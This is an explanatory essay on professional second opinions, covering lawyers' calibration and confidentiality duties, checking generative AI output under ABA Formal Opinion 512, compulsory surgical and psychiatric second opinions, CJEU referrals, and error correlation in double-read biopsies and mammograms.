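Lawyers apply the competence rule to themselves, so it matters how well they judge their own work. The nearest evidence is on how well they predict the results of their cases. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked US lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer stated the minimum outcome that would count as a win and the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers phoned after each case ended to learn the outcome, and got complete results from 481 lawyers in 44 states.

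| Whom the lawyer represented | Average confidence | Achieved the goal or better |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% |
| All lawyers | 64% | 57% |

The average lawyer was overconfident by about 7 points, much less than the internists who faced hard diagnoses. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were the most overconfident. They often work for a share of the winnings, and perhaps they tend to accept cases whose chances they overrate.

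The averages combine underconfident and overconfident lawyers. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right. Above 65%, lawyers were overconfident, and those who claimed a chance of 86% or more met their goals only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. The most confident group still succeeded more often than the least confident (70% against 48%), so Elizabeth Loftus, one of the researchers, isn't quite right when she says in the same press release that more confident lawyers were more likely to fall short. The gap between prediction and result did grow with confidence. Lawyers' confidence is some guide to which cases they will win, but their estimates are too extreme.

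More experienced lawyers were just as overconfident. Lawyers with up to ten years in practice had an average confidence of 65% and succeeded in 57% of cases, while those with more than ten years had an average confidence of 63% and succeeded in 55%. This counts against the theory that poor calibration comes from a lack of feedback, since trial lawyers nearly always find out how their cases ended.

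However, lawyers may not compare the result with what they predicted. At the follow-up call, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had met the goal they originally stated. Of the 208 who fell short, two-thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the outcome. Lawyers who forget their original goal can't learn much from the outcome about how well they predicted it. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also suggest other explanations, such as experienced lawyers taking harder cases or the pressure to appear confident in front of clients.

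Years in practice may also be the wrong thing to measure. The researchers describe an earlier Dutch study by Marijke Malsch, in which lawyers who specialised in a type of criminal case were better calibrated than general practitioners. If that holds elsewhere, the generalists who have the duty to refer are also worse at judging when they need to.

As a remedy, the researchers asked some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before estimating their chances. Their average estimate was 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers'. Most of the reasons concerned the facts of the case, the judge or jury, or the witnesses. Only 3.2% of lawyers' first reasons concerned the skill, preparation or experience of either side's lawyer. Asking lawyers what could go wrong therefore seldom prompted them to think about their own competence, which Rule 1.1 depends on.

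Even the wording of a question can change a lawyer's estimate of how likely an outcome is. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, ran six studies with injury, custody and antitrust cases and found that lawyers gave an outcome a higher probability when it was described in more detail. If a rule required lawyers to consult whenever their confidence fell below, say, 70%, whether they consulted would depend partly on how someone phrased the question.

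All of this evidence is about forecasting, and even a competent lawyer's forecast can fail, for example because a witness changes his story. The sample also left out 331 cases whose trials were postponed beyond the end of the study, and those may have been more complicated. The study didn't assess whether lawyers had misunderstood the law, so it can't show how often they fail to notice that they need help.

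### Asking without exposing the client

A lawyer who realises she needs advice must still keep her client's information confidential when she seeks it. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules protects all information relating to the representation, including the client's identity and even facts on public record. Lawyers in the same firm may normally share such information with one another. The limits are therefore hardest on lawyers who practise alone, since they have no such colleagues and are the most likely to need outside advice.

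The Association's ethics committee addressed the problem in Formal Opinion 98-411 (1998), which *Can We Talk* (Moss and Bridge, 1999) summarises. A purely legal question reveals nothing about the client, and neither does a hypothetical that nobody could connect to a real person. The committee reasoned that a client who hires a lawyer implicitly authorises her to disclose what will help the case. But she needs his explicit consent to reveal privileged information (broadly, what he told her in confidence to get legal advice) if he is identifiable. She also needs it if the colleague might later work out who he is and the information could harm or embarrass him. She should avoid colleagues who may act for the other side, and get a promise of confidentiality.

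The promise matters because the colleague may otherwise owe the client no duty of confidentiality. The State Bar of Texas' *Opinion 673* concludes that a lawyer who answers an informal question has this duty only if he agrees to it. The Utah State Bar considers that the duty may arise even though the person asking is not his client.

In *Ethical Duties Pertaining to Lawyers Consulting Other Lawyers About a Client's Matter* (2019), the Colorado Bar Association committee prefers explicit consent to implied authority because clients may later dispute what they implicitly allowed, and because asking them builds trust. Moss and Bridge point out that a lawyer may not know which facts her colleague needs until they are already talking, which makes it hard to ask the client beforehand for consent to disclose them.

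Asking for advice on an online discussion list is riskier than phoning another lawyer. The American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), known as Formal Opinion 511, concludes that a lawyer's implied authority to share client information does not extend to these lists. The lawyer usually doesn't know who will read the post and can't expect readers to keep it secret, and one of them may represent the other side. The lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent if a reader could reasonably infer, then or later, the client's identity or situation.

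Suppose the bakery's lawyer posts this to her county's list:

> My client opened a family bakery near the courthouse six years ago. A national chain that is about to open here says he copied its name. He admits to me that he visited one of its shops before he chose the name. Can we still argue good faith?

She has named nobody, but most lawyers in the county could identify the bakery from its location and the chain's arrival. They would also learn that there is a dispute, which may not be public. Worst of all, she has revealed a damaging admission that the owner made to her in confidence. The Texas committee tells lawyers to judge the risk of a hypothetical by assuming that the other side's lawyer may see it, and here that lawyer might be a member of the list.

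Removing the courthouse wouldn't help much, because the remaining details would still identify the shop. She could instead ask the list for the leading cases on whether a local business can keep a name that resembles a larger company's trademark. That is much safer, but it doesn't answer her question, which depends on the owner's visit to the other shop. To answer it, she should explain the risks to the owner, get his consent, and phone a trademark specialist who doesn't represent the chain and will promise to keep the conversation private.

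A careful lawyer who consults a colleague informally leaves out facts on purpose, whereas doctors often do so by accident, as in the Denver study. The advice she gets may therefore be wrong for her client even if it correctly answers her question.

Even a general question can reveal too much. The American Bar Association gives the example of a lawyer who asks whether the police may search a rubbish bin outside a home without a warrant. Readers might infer that she has a client whose bin the police searched, that they found evidence, and that she is unsure of the law. She needs the client's consent before asking if readers could also tell who he is. The UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* points out that the client may be obvious from the email address of a lawyer who works for a town or county. Lawyers can ask for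 consent at the start of a case, but the client may not be able to give informed consent to a message the lawyer hasn't written yet.

Some lawyers think the committee undervalued these lists. Zimmerman (2024), in *ABA Formal Opinion 511 Overlooks Importance of Listservs*, says that lawyers post hundreds or thousands of such requests every day. One of his examples seeks a lawyer for an elderly client in a wheelchair who faces eviction over the alleged behaviour of her autistic adult son. A neighbour or the landlord's lawyer might well recognise her. But she needs a lawyer quickly, and a message to hundreds of lawyers may find one sooner than a series of phone calls. She would probably consent if asked, so the example supports the committee's rule more than it undermines it.

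The rules give a lawyer more freedom to consult when she needs advice about her own professional duties. Suppose the bakery's lawyer discovers that her new partner once advised the chain, and wonders whether she must withdraw. Rule 1.6(b)(4) lets her reveal what is necessary to get advice on complying with the rules, without the owner's consent. *Can We Talk?* (O'Roark, 1999) listed no such exception in Kentucky's version of the rule at the time. It cited a commentator who believed that most lawyers consulted without asking the client because they were embarrassed, didn't want to upset the client or wanted to protect themselves first.

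Critics at the time objected that these consultations serve the lawyer, whose interests may be opposed to the client's. But the client also benefits if his lawyer learns that she is about to break a rule. According to JD Supra's *California State Bar Formal Opinion No. 2019-197*, California's ethics committee concluded that seeking such advice does not in itself create a conflict with the client, but that the lawyer must disclose any conflict she discovers as a result. Oddly, the exception lets a lawyer speak more freely about her doubts over professional ethics than over trademark law.

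### Why legal second opinions are hard to study

Law has little data comparable to the medical figures on how often second opinions change a diagnosis or treatment. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues compared lawyers' predictions with the results of their cases, but not with other lawyers' opinions.

Confidentiality is one reason it is hard to study how often lawyers agree. A hospital researcher can often compare two reports in a patient's records, but a law firm is not allowed to show a client's file to an outsider without consent. The first lawyer may not even know that a second opinion exists. When both opinions become known, it is often because something went wrong. In *Kirsch v. Duryea*, a malpractice case decided by the Supreme Court of California, the client had consulted several other lawyers, one of whom examined the file and agreed with the first lawyer's assessment. We know about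 that agreement only because the client later sued, so cases like this don't show how often lawyers agree in general.

It is also harder in law than in medicine to find out who was right. A pathologist can check a scan report against the tissue a surgeon removes, but 59% of the cases in the study of lawyers' predictions settled. One lawyer might tell the bakery owner to settle for $20,000 while another tells him to fight. If he settles, nobody will learn what a jury would have decided. If he fights and loses, the advice to fight may still have been reasonable, because a case with a 60% chance of success fails four times in ten.

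Researchers could avoid some of these problems by giving several lawyers the same anonymised file, as medical researchers do with written cases, and measuring how often the lawyers disagree. To find out whether a second opinion was better than the first, they would need a panel of specialists to judge the advice, or many files from cases that had gone to trial.

### Checking what an AI system produces

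Lawyers now also put questions to AI systems, and the duty of competence covers how they use the answers. *Competence*, an annotated edition of Rule 1.1, describes a 2012 change to the rule's official comment, under which lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied the duty to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers must check the output independently, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, and may not leave work that calls for professional judgement entirely to the tool. Before filing anything in court, they must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors.

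The committee does not require lawyers to redo all of an AI tool's work. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts can first test the tool on a smaller batch and compare its summaries with her own reading. If they are accurate, she may not need to read all the rest. How much she checks then depends on how the tool has performed, not on how confident its answers sound. But the test is informative only if the remaining contracts resemble the ones she read, because a tool that summarises 50 standard leases correctly may still miss an unusual clause in the 51st.

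## What happens when a second opinion is required by rule?

A rule can require a second opinion even when the first professional is sure. It could therefore catch the mistakes of doctors and lawyers who don't realise they need help, but it also means reviewing many decisions that were right.

Three compulsory schemes show how this works in practice.

| Scheme | What triggers the second opinion | Who gives it | What it can do |
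|---|---|---|---|
| Planned surgery under some American health insurance | A surgeon recommends an operation on the insurer's list | Another doctor | In some programmes, stop the insurer paying; in others, only advise |
| Psychiatric treatment without consent in England and Wales | A set period of treatment, a major change of treatment, or electroconvulsive therapy | A psychiatrist whom the regulator appoints | Approve all, part or none of the treatment |
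| EU law in national courts | A question of EU law reaches a court whose decisions nobody can appeal | The Court of Justice of the European Union | Settle the question of law, but not the case |

None of these schemes tested whether a rule works better than leaving the choice to the professional. A simulation with breast biopsies did.

### A second doctor before surgery

In 1972, Dr Eugene McCarthy set up a second-opinion programme in New York with a benefit fund for workers. Two years later he reported that the second doctors had not confirmed 18.7% of the recommended operations, and that the programme saved $2.63 for every dollar it cost. According to *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, Congress wanted to spend less on unnecessary surgery, and in 1976 Massachusetts and Michigan began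 requiring second opinions for Medicaid patients. By 1990, 14 states required them.

Whether a patient needed a second opinion depended on the type of operation. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, Washington listed two procedures and Colorado 27, while Oregon covered every planned operation that required a hospital stay. All 13 states other than Oregon listed hysterectomy, and 12 of them listed removing the tonsils or adenoids. Most states had chosen common, expensive operations when their programmes began, and some had not changed their lists since the early 1980s.

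Half the states allowed only doctors from an approved panel to give the second opinion. Seven barred those doctors from performing the operation, which removed an obvious reason to recommend it. Ten states denied coverage for the surgery if the patient skipped the second opinion. But patients could usually ignore the opinion once they had it, because nine states paid for the operation even if the second doctor disagreed.

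In the eight states with recent figures, the share of operations that the second doctor did not confirm ranged from 0.59% in Oregon to 10.6% in Michigan, with an average of 4.9%. In Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington, about half the patients whose second doctor disagreed had the operation anyway.

A private programme had similar results. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* reports that second doctors did not confirm the proposed operation in 490 (9%) of 5,601 consultations for a joint trust fund's members and their families. Insurance claims for the next two years showed no operation for 62% of those 490 patients, about 5% of everyone who had a consultation. Disagreement was most common in plastic and reconstructive surgery (41%) and gynaecology (22%).

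The three states with the lowest rates of disagreement paid for surgery only if the second doctor confirmed it, while the five with the highest rates paid regardless. Perhaps second doctors hesitated to disagree when that would deny a patient the operation, or surgeons were more careful about what they recommended when a disagreement would cost them the fee. Oregon's rate may also be low because many of the operations it reviewed were ones nobody would question. Eight states are too few to separate these explanations.

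### Operations that surgeons never proposed

Compulsory review can also lead surgeons to propose fewer operations because they know that another doctor will check, which the Inspector General's office calls the *sentinel effect*. The research firm Abt Associates evaluated the Massachusetts programme in the early 1980s and found that it cut the volume of surgery by 20% and saved about $1 million a year. Abt concluded that voluntary programmes could not achieve such savings because too few patients took part.

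A rough calculation suggests that most of this reduction came from deterrence. Suppose surgeons would have performed 1,000 operations without the programme and performed 800 with it. If second doctors reject 10% of proposals and half of those patients go ahead anyway, the reviews stop only 5% of the proposed operations. Surgeons must then have proposed about 842 operations for 800 to go ahead. So of the 200 operations avoided, the reviews stopped about 42, and surgeons never proposed the other 158.

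Surgeons may not account for all of the 158, since some patients may have given up when they learned they needed another appointment. The fall in volume also doesn't show that the missing operations were unnecessary. A surgeon who dislikes having colleagues question his judgement might drop borderline cases in which surgery would have helped.

A required second opinion can deter surgeons from proposing doubtful operations, which makes the rate of disagreement hard to interpret. If second doctors confirm nearly everything, the programme may be useless, or it may be deterring surgeons very well. Insurers took the first view. By 1990, companies covering more than 47 million people had stopped marketing second opinions as a separate product, because the reviews usually confirmed the surgery and the early savings were no longer possible.

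Michigan ended its programme that year, partly because half the patients ignored a negative opinion. Its separate review of hospital admissions had found that only about 3% of the surgeries it examined were unnecessary. Michigan officials thought surgeons had changed their habits and got used to having others review their work, which suggests the programme had succeeded. If so, dropping it might have let the old habits return, but Michigan kept reviewing admissions, so surgeons still expected a check. Most other states had also chosen to approve treatment in advance rather than pay for a second consultation.

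The evidence on savings had weakened too. Wisconsin's programme saved money according to a 1981 evaluation and broke even in 1985. A later evaluation found that it reduced surgery for the two procedures examined so far, but saved more than it cost for only one. In 1983 the HHS Office of Inspector General had urged the federal government to make second opinions compulsory for Medicaid and Medicare, and predicted savings of $157 million a year. The government proposed a rule for Medicaid in 1986 but never adopted it, and the Inspector General's office eventually agreed that the data were too limited to justify one.

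*Cost and Value of Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a review of the research, found that every study lacked a suitable control group, a full measure of costs and outcomes, or enough time and scale. It is therefore unclear whether patients who avoided surgery were better off. It is also unclear whether patients benefit from most second opinions they choose to get themselves.

The *New Jersey Administrative Code* still requires a second opinion for four planned operations under Medicaid. The rule applies even if a surgeon recommends one of them to a patient already in hospital. The hospital should then discharge her, let her get the second opinion in the usual way, and readmit her if she chooses surgery, so the rule's main effect on her may be an extra trip to hospital.

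### Psychiatric treatment without consent

The Mental Health Act 1983 lets hospitals in England and Wales detain people with a mental illness and treat them without their consent. After a certain point, the psychiatrist in charge needs approval from a *second opinion appointed doctor*, an independent consultant psychiatrist. The Care Quality Commission, the health regulator that runs the service in England, sets out the triggers in Care Quality Commission's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* (2026). They apply when a patient refuses treatment or can't consent to it:

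- A detained patient has been on medication for three months.
- A patient has spent a month on a community treatment order, which sets conditions for living outside hospital.
- The treatment changes significantly.
- The psychiatrist recommends electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which passes an electric current through the brain.

Normally a doctor can treat a patient because the patient consents. When a psychiatrist treats a patient without consent, the psychiatrist's confidence can't replace that permission. The second opinion therefore serves partly to authorize the treatment, and it would still have a purpose if the first psychiatrist were always right.

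In the year to March 2025, the appointed doctors completed 10,851 reviews with a recorded outcome. They approved 79% of treatment plans without change, made slight changes to 17% and significant changes to 3%, and issued no certificate for 2%. The Commission cites these changes as evidence that the service is an important safeguard. Most of the changes were minor, though, and the figures don't show whether patients did better on the revised plans. They also leave out any deterrent effect, since a psychiatrist who expects a review may prescribe more cautiously from the start, as surgeons apparently did in Massachusetts.

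The appointed doctors see a plan that a colleague has already written, and most consultations take place online. Both could make them more likely to approve it. As a further check, hospitals must later report to the Commission on the treatment an appointed doctor has certified. About one in five of the 3,758 reports that year needed some follow-up. For example, the panel of clinicians who read them asked whether patients on high doses of antipsychotic drugs were getting the extra physical health checks they needed. If the panel has concerns, the Commission may withdraw the certificate and require a new second opinion.

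The main side effect is delay. Hospitals made 15,999 requests, the most in five years, and later cancelled 27% of them, most often because the patient had been discharged. Some of those patients may have spent their whole detention on treatment they had not agreed to, without an independent review. The average wait for patients on community treatment orders rose to 94 days. Even if a psychiatrist requested the review on the first day of the order, it would take place, on average, about two months after the order's first month had ended.

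Waits also differed by ethnicity. Detained patients who were Black or Black British waited 21 days on average, compared with 16 for White British patients. For patients on community treatment orders, the gap was 30 days. The Commission doesn't know why. It removes identifying details from requests before an appointed doctor accepts them, so those doctors can't be choosing patients by ethnicity.

A reform that became law in December 2025 will require more second opinions. Hospitals treating a detained patient without consent will need one sooner. Doctors will also need an appointed doctor's certification to give urgent ECT to a patient who is capable of deciding and refuses it, or who can't decide now but validly refused it in advance.

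The government will probably phase in the changes over ten years. The Care Quality Commission expects demand to rise significantly, but the appointed doctors are all consultant psychiatrists, who are in short supply nationwide. Unless the commission finds more of them, patients may not get a second opinion much sooner, even if they gain the right to one earlier.

### When a court calls the answer obvious

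Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets national courts ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what EU law means. A court whose decisions can't be appealed must in principle ask whenever such a question comes up. The CJEU answers the question but doesn't decide the case (CJEU, *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons*, 2026). The national court then applies the answer, which also binds other courts that face the same issue. This resembles a consultation because the national court keeps the case, but the court must follow the advice and, if its decisions can't be appealed, must also seek it.

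The duty falls on top courts because no higher national court can correct them. If one misreads EU law, lower courts may follow it for years, and the same law will mean different things in different countries. The CJEU has the authority to settle the question, so national judges must follow its answer even if they think they understand the law better.

In *Cilfit* (1982), the CJEU ruled that a top court need not refer a question if it is irrelevant to the case, if the CJEU has already answered it, or if the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. The last exception lets a court that is confident but wrong avoid asking, much as an overconfident doctor might not seek a second opinion. The judges are supposed to be convinced that the answer would be just as obvious to the CJEU and to courts in other member states, but they have to assess that themselves.

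Removing the exception would send far more questions to the CJEU. In 2021 Advocate General Michal Bobek, an adviser to the court, urged it to revise the *Cilfit* test. Debrecen Sun's *The Court should revisit its case law* (2021) summarises his argument that requests were already rising at a staggering rate and that top courts could not feasibly refer every question that left any reasonable doubt.

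The CJEU kept the three exceptions when it decided that case, *Consorzio Italian Management*, later in 2021. It changed how courts should judge whether an answer is obvious, though the commentary *CILFIT Still Fits* calls the change slight. The bigger change was a duty to give reasons. A top court that decides not to refer a question must show that one of the exceptions applies, according to the CJEU's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021). *The CILFIT Criteria Clarified and Extended for National Courts of Last Resort* describes this duty as a way to limit national courts' discretion by making its use more transparent.

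Later cases extended the duty to courts that turn away most appeals. In *KUBERA* (2024), the Slovenian Supreme Court asked whether it had to consider referring a question to the CJEU when deciding whether to hear an appeal. The CJEU ruled that a top court can't refuse permission to appeal without first considering a referral (Urankar, 2024, *A Landmark Ruling by the CJEU in KUBERA v. Republic of Slovenia*).

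The CJEU's *Remling* (2026) concerned a Moroccan man whose wife and children were Dutch and lived in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities refused him a residence permit because he already had one in Spain. A lower court said he had to prove his children could not live in Spain too. He appealed to the Dutch Council of State and asked it to consult the CJEU, pointing out that Dutch courts disagreed about who had to prove what. The Council of State thought earlier CJEU judgments made the answer clear. It wanted to dismiss the appeal with a standard paragraph that didn't explain why it had not referred the question.

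The Council of State's immigration judges decided 11,047 cases between 2020 and 2023 and gave only summary reasons in 85% of them. The Council told the CJEU that it examined every appeal fully, even when its judgment didn't show this, and that explaining each refusal to refer a question to the CJEU would take a lot of time.

The CJEU rejected this argument. It held that whenever a party relies on EU law, a top court must say "specifically and concretely" why an exception applies, even if nobody has asked for a reference. The only appeals exempt from this duty are those inadmissible on purely procedural grounds. To save time, a top court may adopt the lower court's explanation, if there is one.

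The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a separate treaty, bases a narrower duty on the right to a fair trial. The duty applies only if a party has asked for a reference and argued for it. Sud.ua's *If a national court refuses to refer to the EU Court* describes a German case in which the Federal Court said it had considered a reference but did not explain why it thought one unnecessary. The human rights court found a violation.

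Having to give reasons makes it harder for judges to overlook a question. It also lets outsiders check claims that an answer is obvious. For example, if the Council of State wrote that it was obvious who bore the burden of proof, a reader could point to the Dutch courts that had disagreed about it.

Judges can sincerely explain a mistaken belief. American lawyers, for example, did not become less confident when they listed reasons why they might lose. Judges might take more care because they have to publish their reasons, but none of the judgments or commentaries measure whether they do. The losing party has no further appeal in the national courts, even if the judges are mistaken.

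The burden falls on the busiest courts. *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral*, a commentary on *KUBERA*, warns that applying the duty rigorously would threaten effective decision-making in top courts. Sacha Prechal, a former CJEU judge, told Courthouse News before the *Remling* ruling that courts should not have to spell everything out in every case. The ruling is partly in line with her view, since it still allows short explanations if they fit the case.

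There is no figure for how often consulting the CJEU changes the result. A national court normally asks before it decides, so there may be no first decision to compare with the final one. It would be more useful to know how often courts were wrong when they called an answer obvious, but those questions never reached the CJEU.

### Reviewing every biopsy or only the doubtful ones

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*, compared second opinions required by rule with those prompted by a pathologist's own doubt. In the study, 115 American pathologists each read one slide from each of 60 breast biopsies, out of a set of 240. They sorted the biopsies into four categories: harmless, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three experts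 agreed on the correct category for each biopsy. The pathologists also recorded whether the case seemed difficult or borderline, whether they would want a second opinion, and whether their laboratory would require one.

No pathologist actually consulted another. Instead, the researchers combined the independent readings by computer. If the first two readers disagreed, a third settled the matter by majority, and if all three disagreed, the middle category counted as the answer. Repeating this for every possible trio produced more than five million combinations, which the researchers used to test 12 rules for when to get a second opinion and from whom. Four of the results were:

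| Which cases get a second opinion | Share of readings in the wrong category |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Those the first pathologist calls invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those for which the first pathologist wants one or the laboratory requires one | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |

Reviewing everything worked best among the strategies that did not select pathologists by experience. The second and third readers came from the same group as the first, so the result is also some evidence that asking an equal can help. The improvement is partly due to the third reader, though, because someone has to choose when two equally good pathologists disagree.

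The pathologists' doubts helped identify the readings that were more likely to be wrong. They wanted a second opinion for 35% of all readings, but for 66% of those they had classed as atypia, the category in which single readers did worst. They were also right more often about the cases they didn't flag than about those they did. Their doubts were more informative than those of the internists in the confidence experiment, who were nearly as sure about hard cases as easy ones. Still, reviewing the unflagged cases also reduced errors. The strategies that used a second opinion only when the first pathologist was in doubt all had error rates of at least 19.2%.

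Whether those extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how many it takes to prevent one error. For every 1,000 biopsies, reviewing all 1,000 prevents 66 errors, and reviewing only those that the pathologist or the laboratory would send prevents 55. If the second strategy covers half the biopsies, it takes about nine reviews to prevent an error. Extending the rule to the other 500 biopsies would prevent only 11 more errors, or one for about every 45 reviews. By the reasoning behind referral thresholds, a laboratory should review everything only if preventing one error is worth at least 45 reviews.

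The comparison may overstate how well second opinions work when pathologists request them only if in doubt, because ticking a box to request one takes no effort. In a real laboratory, a pathologist may hesitate to bother a colleague, as many hospital doctors do. Compulsory review avoids this problem.

Laboratories seem to require second opinions in the wrong cases. About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. Yet single readers misclassified only 3.9% of invasive cancers, compared with 15.9% of DCIS and 52.2% of atypia. The small improvement from reviewing only invasive diagnoses could have been due to chance.

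The policy is still defensible, since a woman wrongly diagnosed with invasive cancer may undergo harsh treatment she doesn't need. The rule also applies to only a tenth of readings. If its estimated benefit is real, it prevents one error for every 13 reviews, slightly better than one for every 15 when all readings are reviewed. But it can't catch an invasive cancer that the first pathologist mistakes for something milder, because that diagnosis doesn't trigger a review.

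A broader rule requires a second opinion for every initial diagnosis of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer. Under this rule, the share of harmless biopsies that pathologists wrongly put in a more serious category fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. Like the narrower rule, it doesn't catch cases that the first pathologist wrongly calls harmless, because nobody rechecks those biopsies.

Who gives the second opinion also matters. Pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week were wrong 21.5% of the time on their own, compared with 26.4% for the others. When the first reader and all the reviewers came from the more experienced group, the error rate fell to 14.3%, the lowest of any strategy. But Elmore and colleagues doubt that experienced pathologists could handle the millions of breast biopsies done each year.

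The error rates are higher than in ordinary practice because the researchers chose many difficult cases. Pathologists at work can also look at more than one slide and often know what the first reader concluded. The study measured agreement with experts, not patient outcomes. Even with a second opinion on every case, readers disagreed with the experts on more than 34% of atypia cases.

A universal rule can help even less with other kinds of tissue. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* used the same method for biopsies of moles and melanomas, the kind the family doctor's patient would have. Second opinions on every case reduced the error rate only from 47.9% to 44.8%. When one reader is wrong nearly half the time, a second and third from the same group will often make the same mistake, so the majority vote will be wrong too.

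## How independent must a second opinion be?

A second reader can correct a mistake only if she doesn't make the same one. Suppose two radiologists each miss 20% of the cancers on screening X-rays. If their misses are unrelated, the second will miss 20% of the cancers that the first missed, so 4% of all the cancers will be missed by both (0.2 × 0.2). But if dense tissue hides a tumour from one radiologist, it probably hides the tumour from the other too, so the share missed by both will be higher than 4%.

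The *error correlation* between two readers measures this overlap. It is 0 if one reader's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same cases.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Score each reader 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If both have the same error rate, e, each score has an average of e and a variance of e(1 − e). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both readers are wrong, so its average is the chance that both are wrong, b. The covariance of the scores is b − e², and dividing it by the variance gives the correlation, ρ:

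ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

Rearranging this gives

b = e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, b is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The two radiologists now miss the same 12% of the cancers, three times the 4% they would both miss if their errors were independent, although each still misses 20% overall.

By the same formula, the second reader correctly answers a share (1 − e)(1 − ρ) of the questions the first gets wrong, which is 80% for independent readers and 40% at a correlation of 0.5. The last column of the table applies to yes-or-no questions that each reader gets wrong 20% of the time.

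| Error correlation | Both wrong | First reader's mistakes that the second gets right | Chance of being wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

A less accurate reader can therefore catch more mistakes than a more accurate one. A reader who is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the first reader, catches 70% of the first reader's mistakes. A colleague who is as accurate as the first reader, but whose errors correlate with the first reader's at 0.5, catches only 40%. But the less accurate reader also disputes 30% of the first reader's correct answers, compared with 10% for the colleague. Her advice is useful only if someone can work out whether she or the first reader is right.

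### What a second reader adds

The largest measurements come from breast screening, because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram. The second reading is *blind* if the second reader doesn't know what the first concluded, and *open* if she knows or can find out.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screening examinations in the southern Netherlands. Two of 13 radiologists read each examination blind, and the programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also recalled 612 more women, or about seven for each additional cancer found, compared with just under five recalls per cancer for the first readers.

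These numbers allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the first and second readers' errors. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed cancer in 162 women whom the programme had not recalled, and six more cancers were found because the staff who took the images had raised a concern. These cases bring the total to 866 cancers. The first readers missed 250 of them (29%), and both readers missed 168 (19%). If the second readers were as good as the first, the correlation was about 0.54. Independent second readers would have found about 178 of the 250 cancers that the first readers missed, instead of 82.

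The true correlation is probably lower, because some of the 162 later cancers were too small to see at screening or did not exist yet. Missing those shouldn't count as a shared mistake. If half of the 162 were undetectable, the correlation falls to about 0.38.

The extra cancers may also have been less dangerous. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were of the least aggressive grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some might never have caused harm. Coolen and colleagues also can't be sure that the first readers would have worked the same way without a colleague to catch their mistakes.

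Second readers seem to add less in open reading. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 mammograms from the same part of the Netherlands. The second radiologist could see the first one's answer but tried not to look before deciding. One radiologist found 63.9% of the cancers. Referring every woman either radiologist flagged would have raised this only to 68.8%, so the second reader caught about 14% of the first reader's misses, compared with 33% in the blind study. The same calculation as before gives a correlation of about 0.79. The open study also used film instead of digital images and referred far fewer women, which may have contributed to the difference.

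Duijm and colleagues also tested pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, as second readers. They read every mammogram before the radiologists, who did not know what the radiographers had concluded. Adding a pair of radiographers to one radiologist raised the share of cancers found to 75.2%, more than adding a second radiologist did. But the radiographers would have added about 760 referrals to find 87 more cancers, whereas the second radiologist added 158 to find 38. Some of the radiographers' advantage therefore came from referring women more readily, rather than from seeing what radiologists overlook.

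### When the second reader can see the first answer

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Dutch screening programme, which alternated monthly between blind and open reading, found 83% of cancers with blind reading and 76% with open reading. Blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue, because blind readers disagree more and the programme recalled women whenever the readers disagreed.

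Cooper and colleagues looked for the same effect in the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements. The second reader was blind to the first reader's decision for 34% of the women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the probability that the second also recalled her was 74.7% in open reading and 69.8% in blind reading. When the first reader cleared a woman, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time in both conditions. Knowing the first reader's decision seems to have made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but no more likely to agree with a clearance.

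At most of the centres, a recall that both readers support doesn't go to a third reader. For every 1,000 women whom the first reader wanted to recall, open reading produced about 56 fewer disagreements, and so fewer chances to reverse a false alarm. English centres that read blind recalled slightly fewer women in the end (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers.

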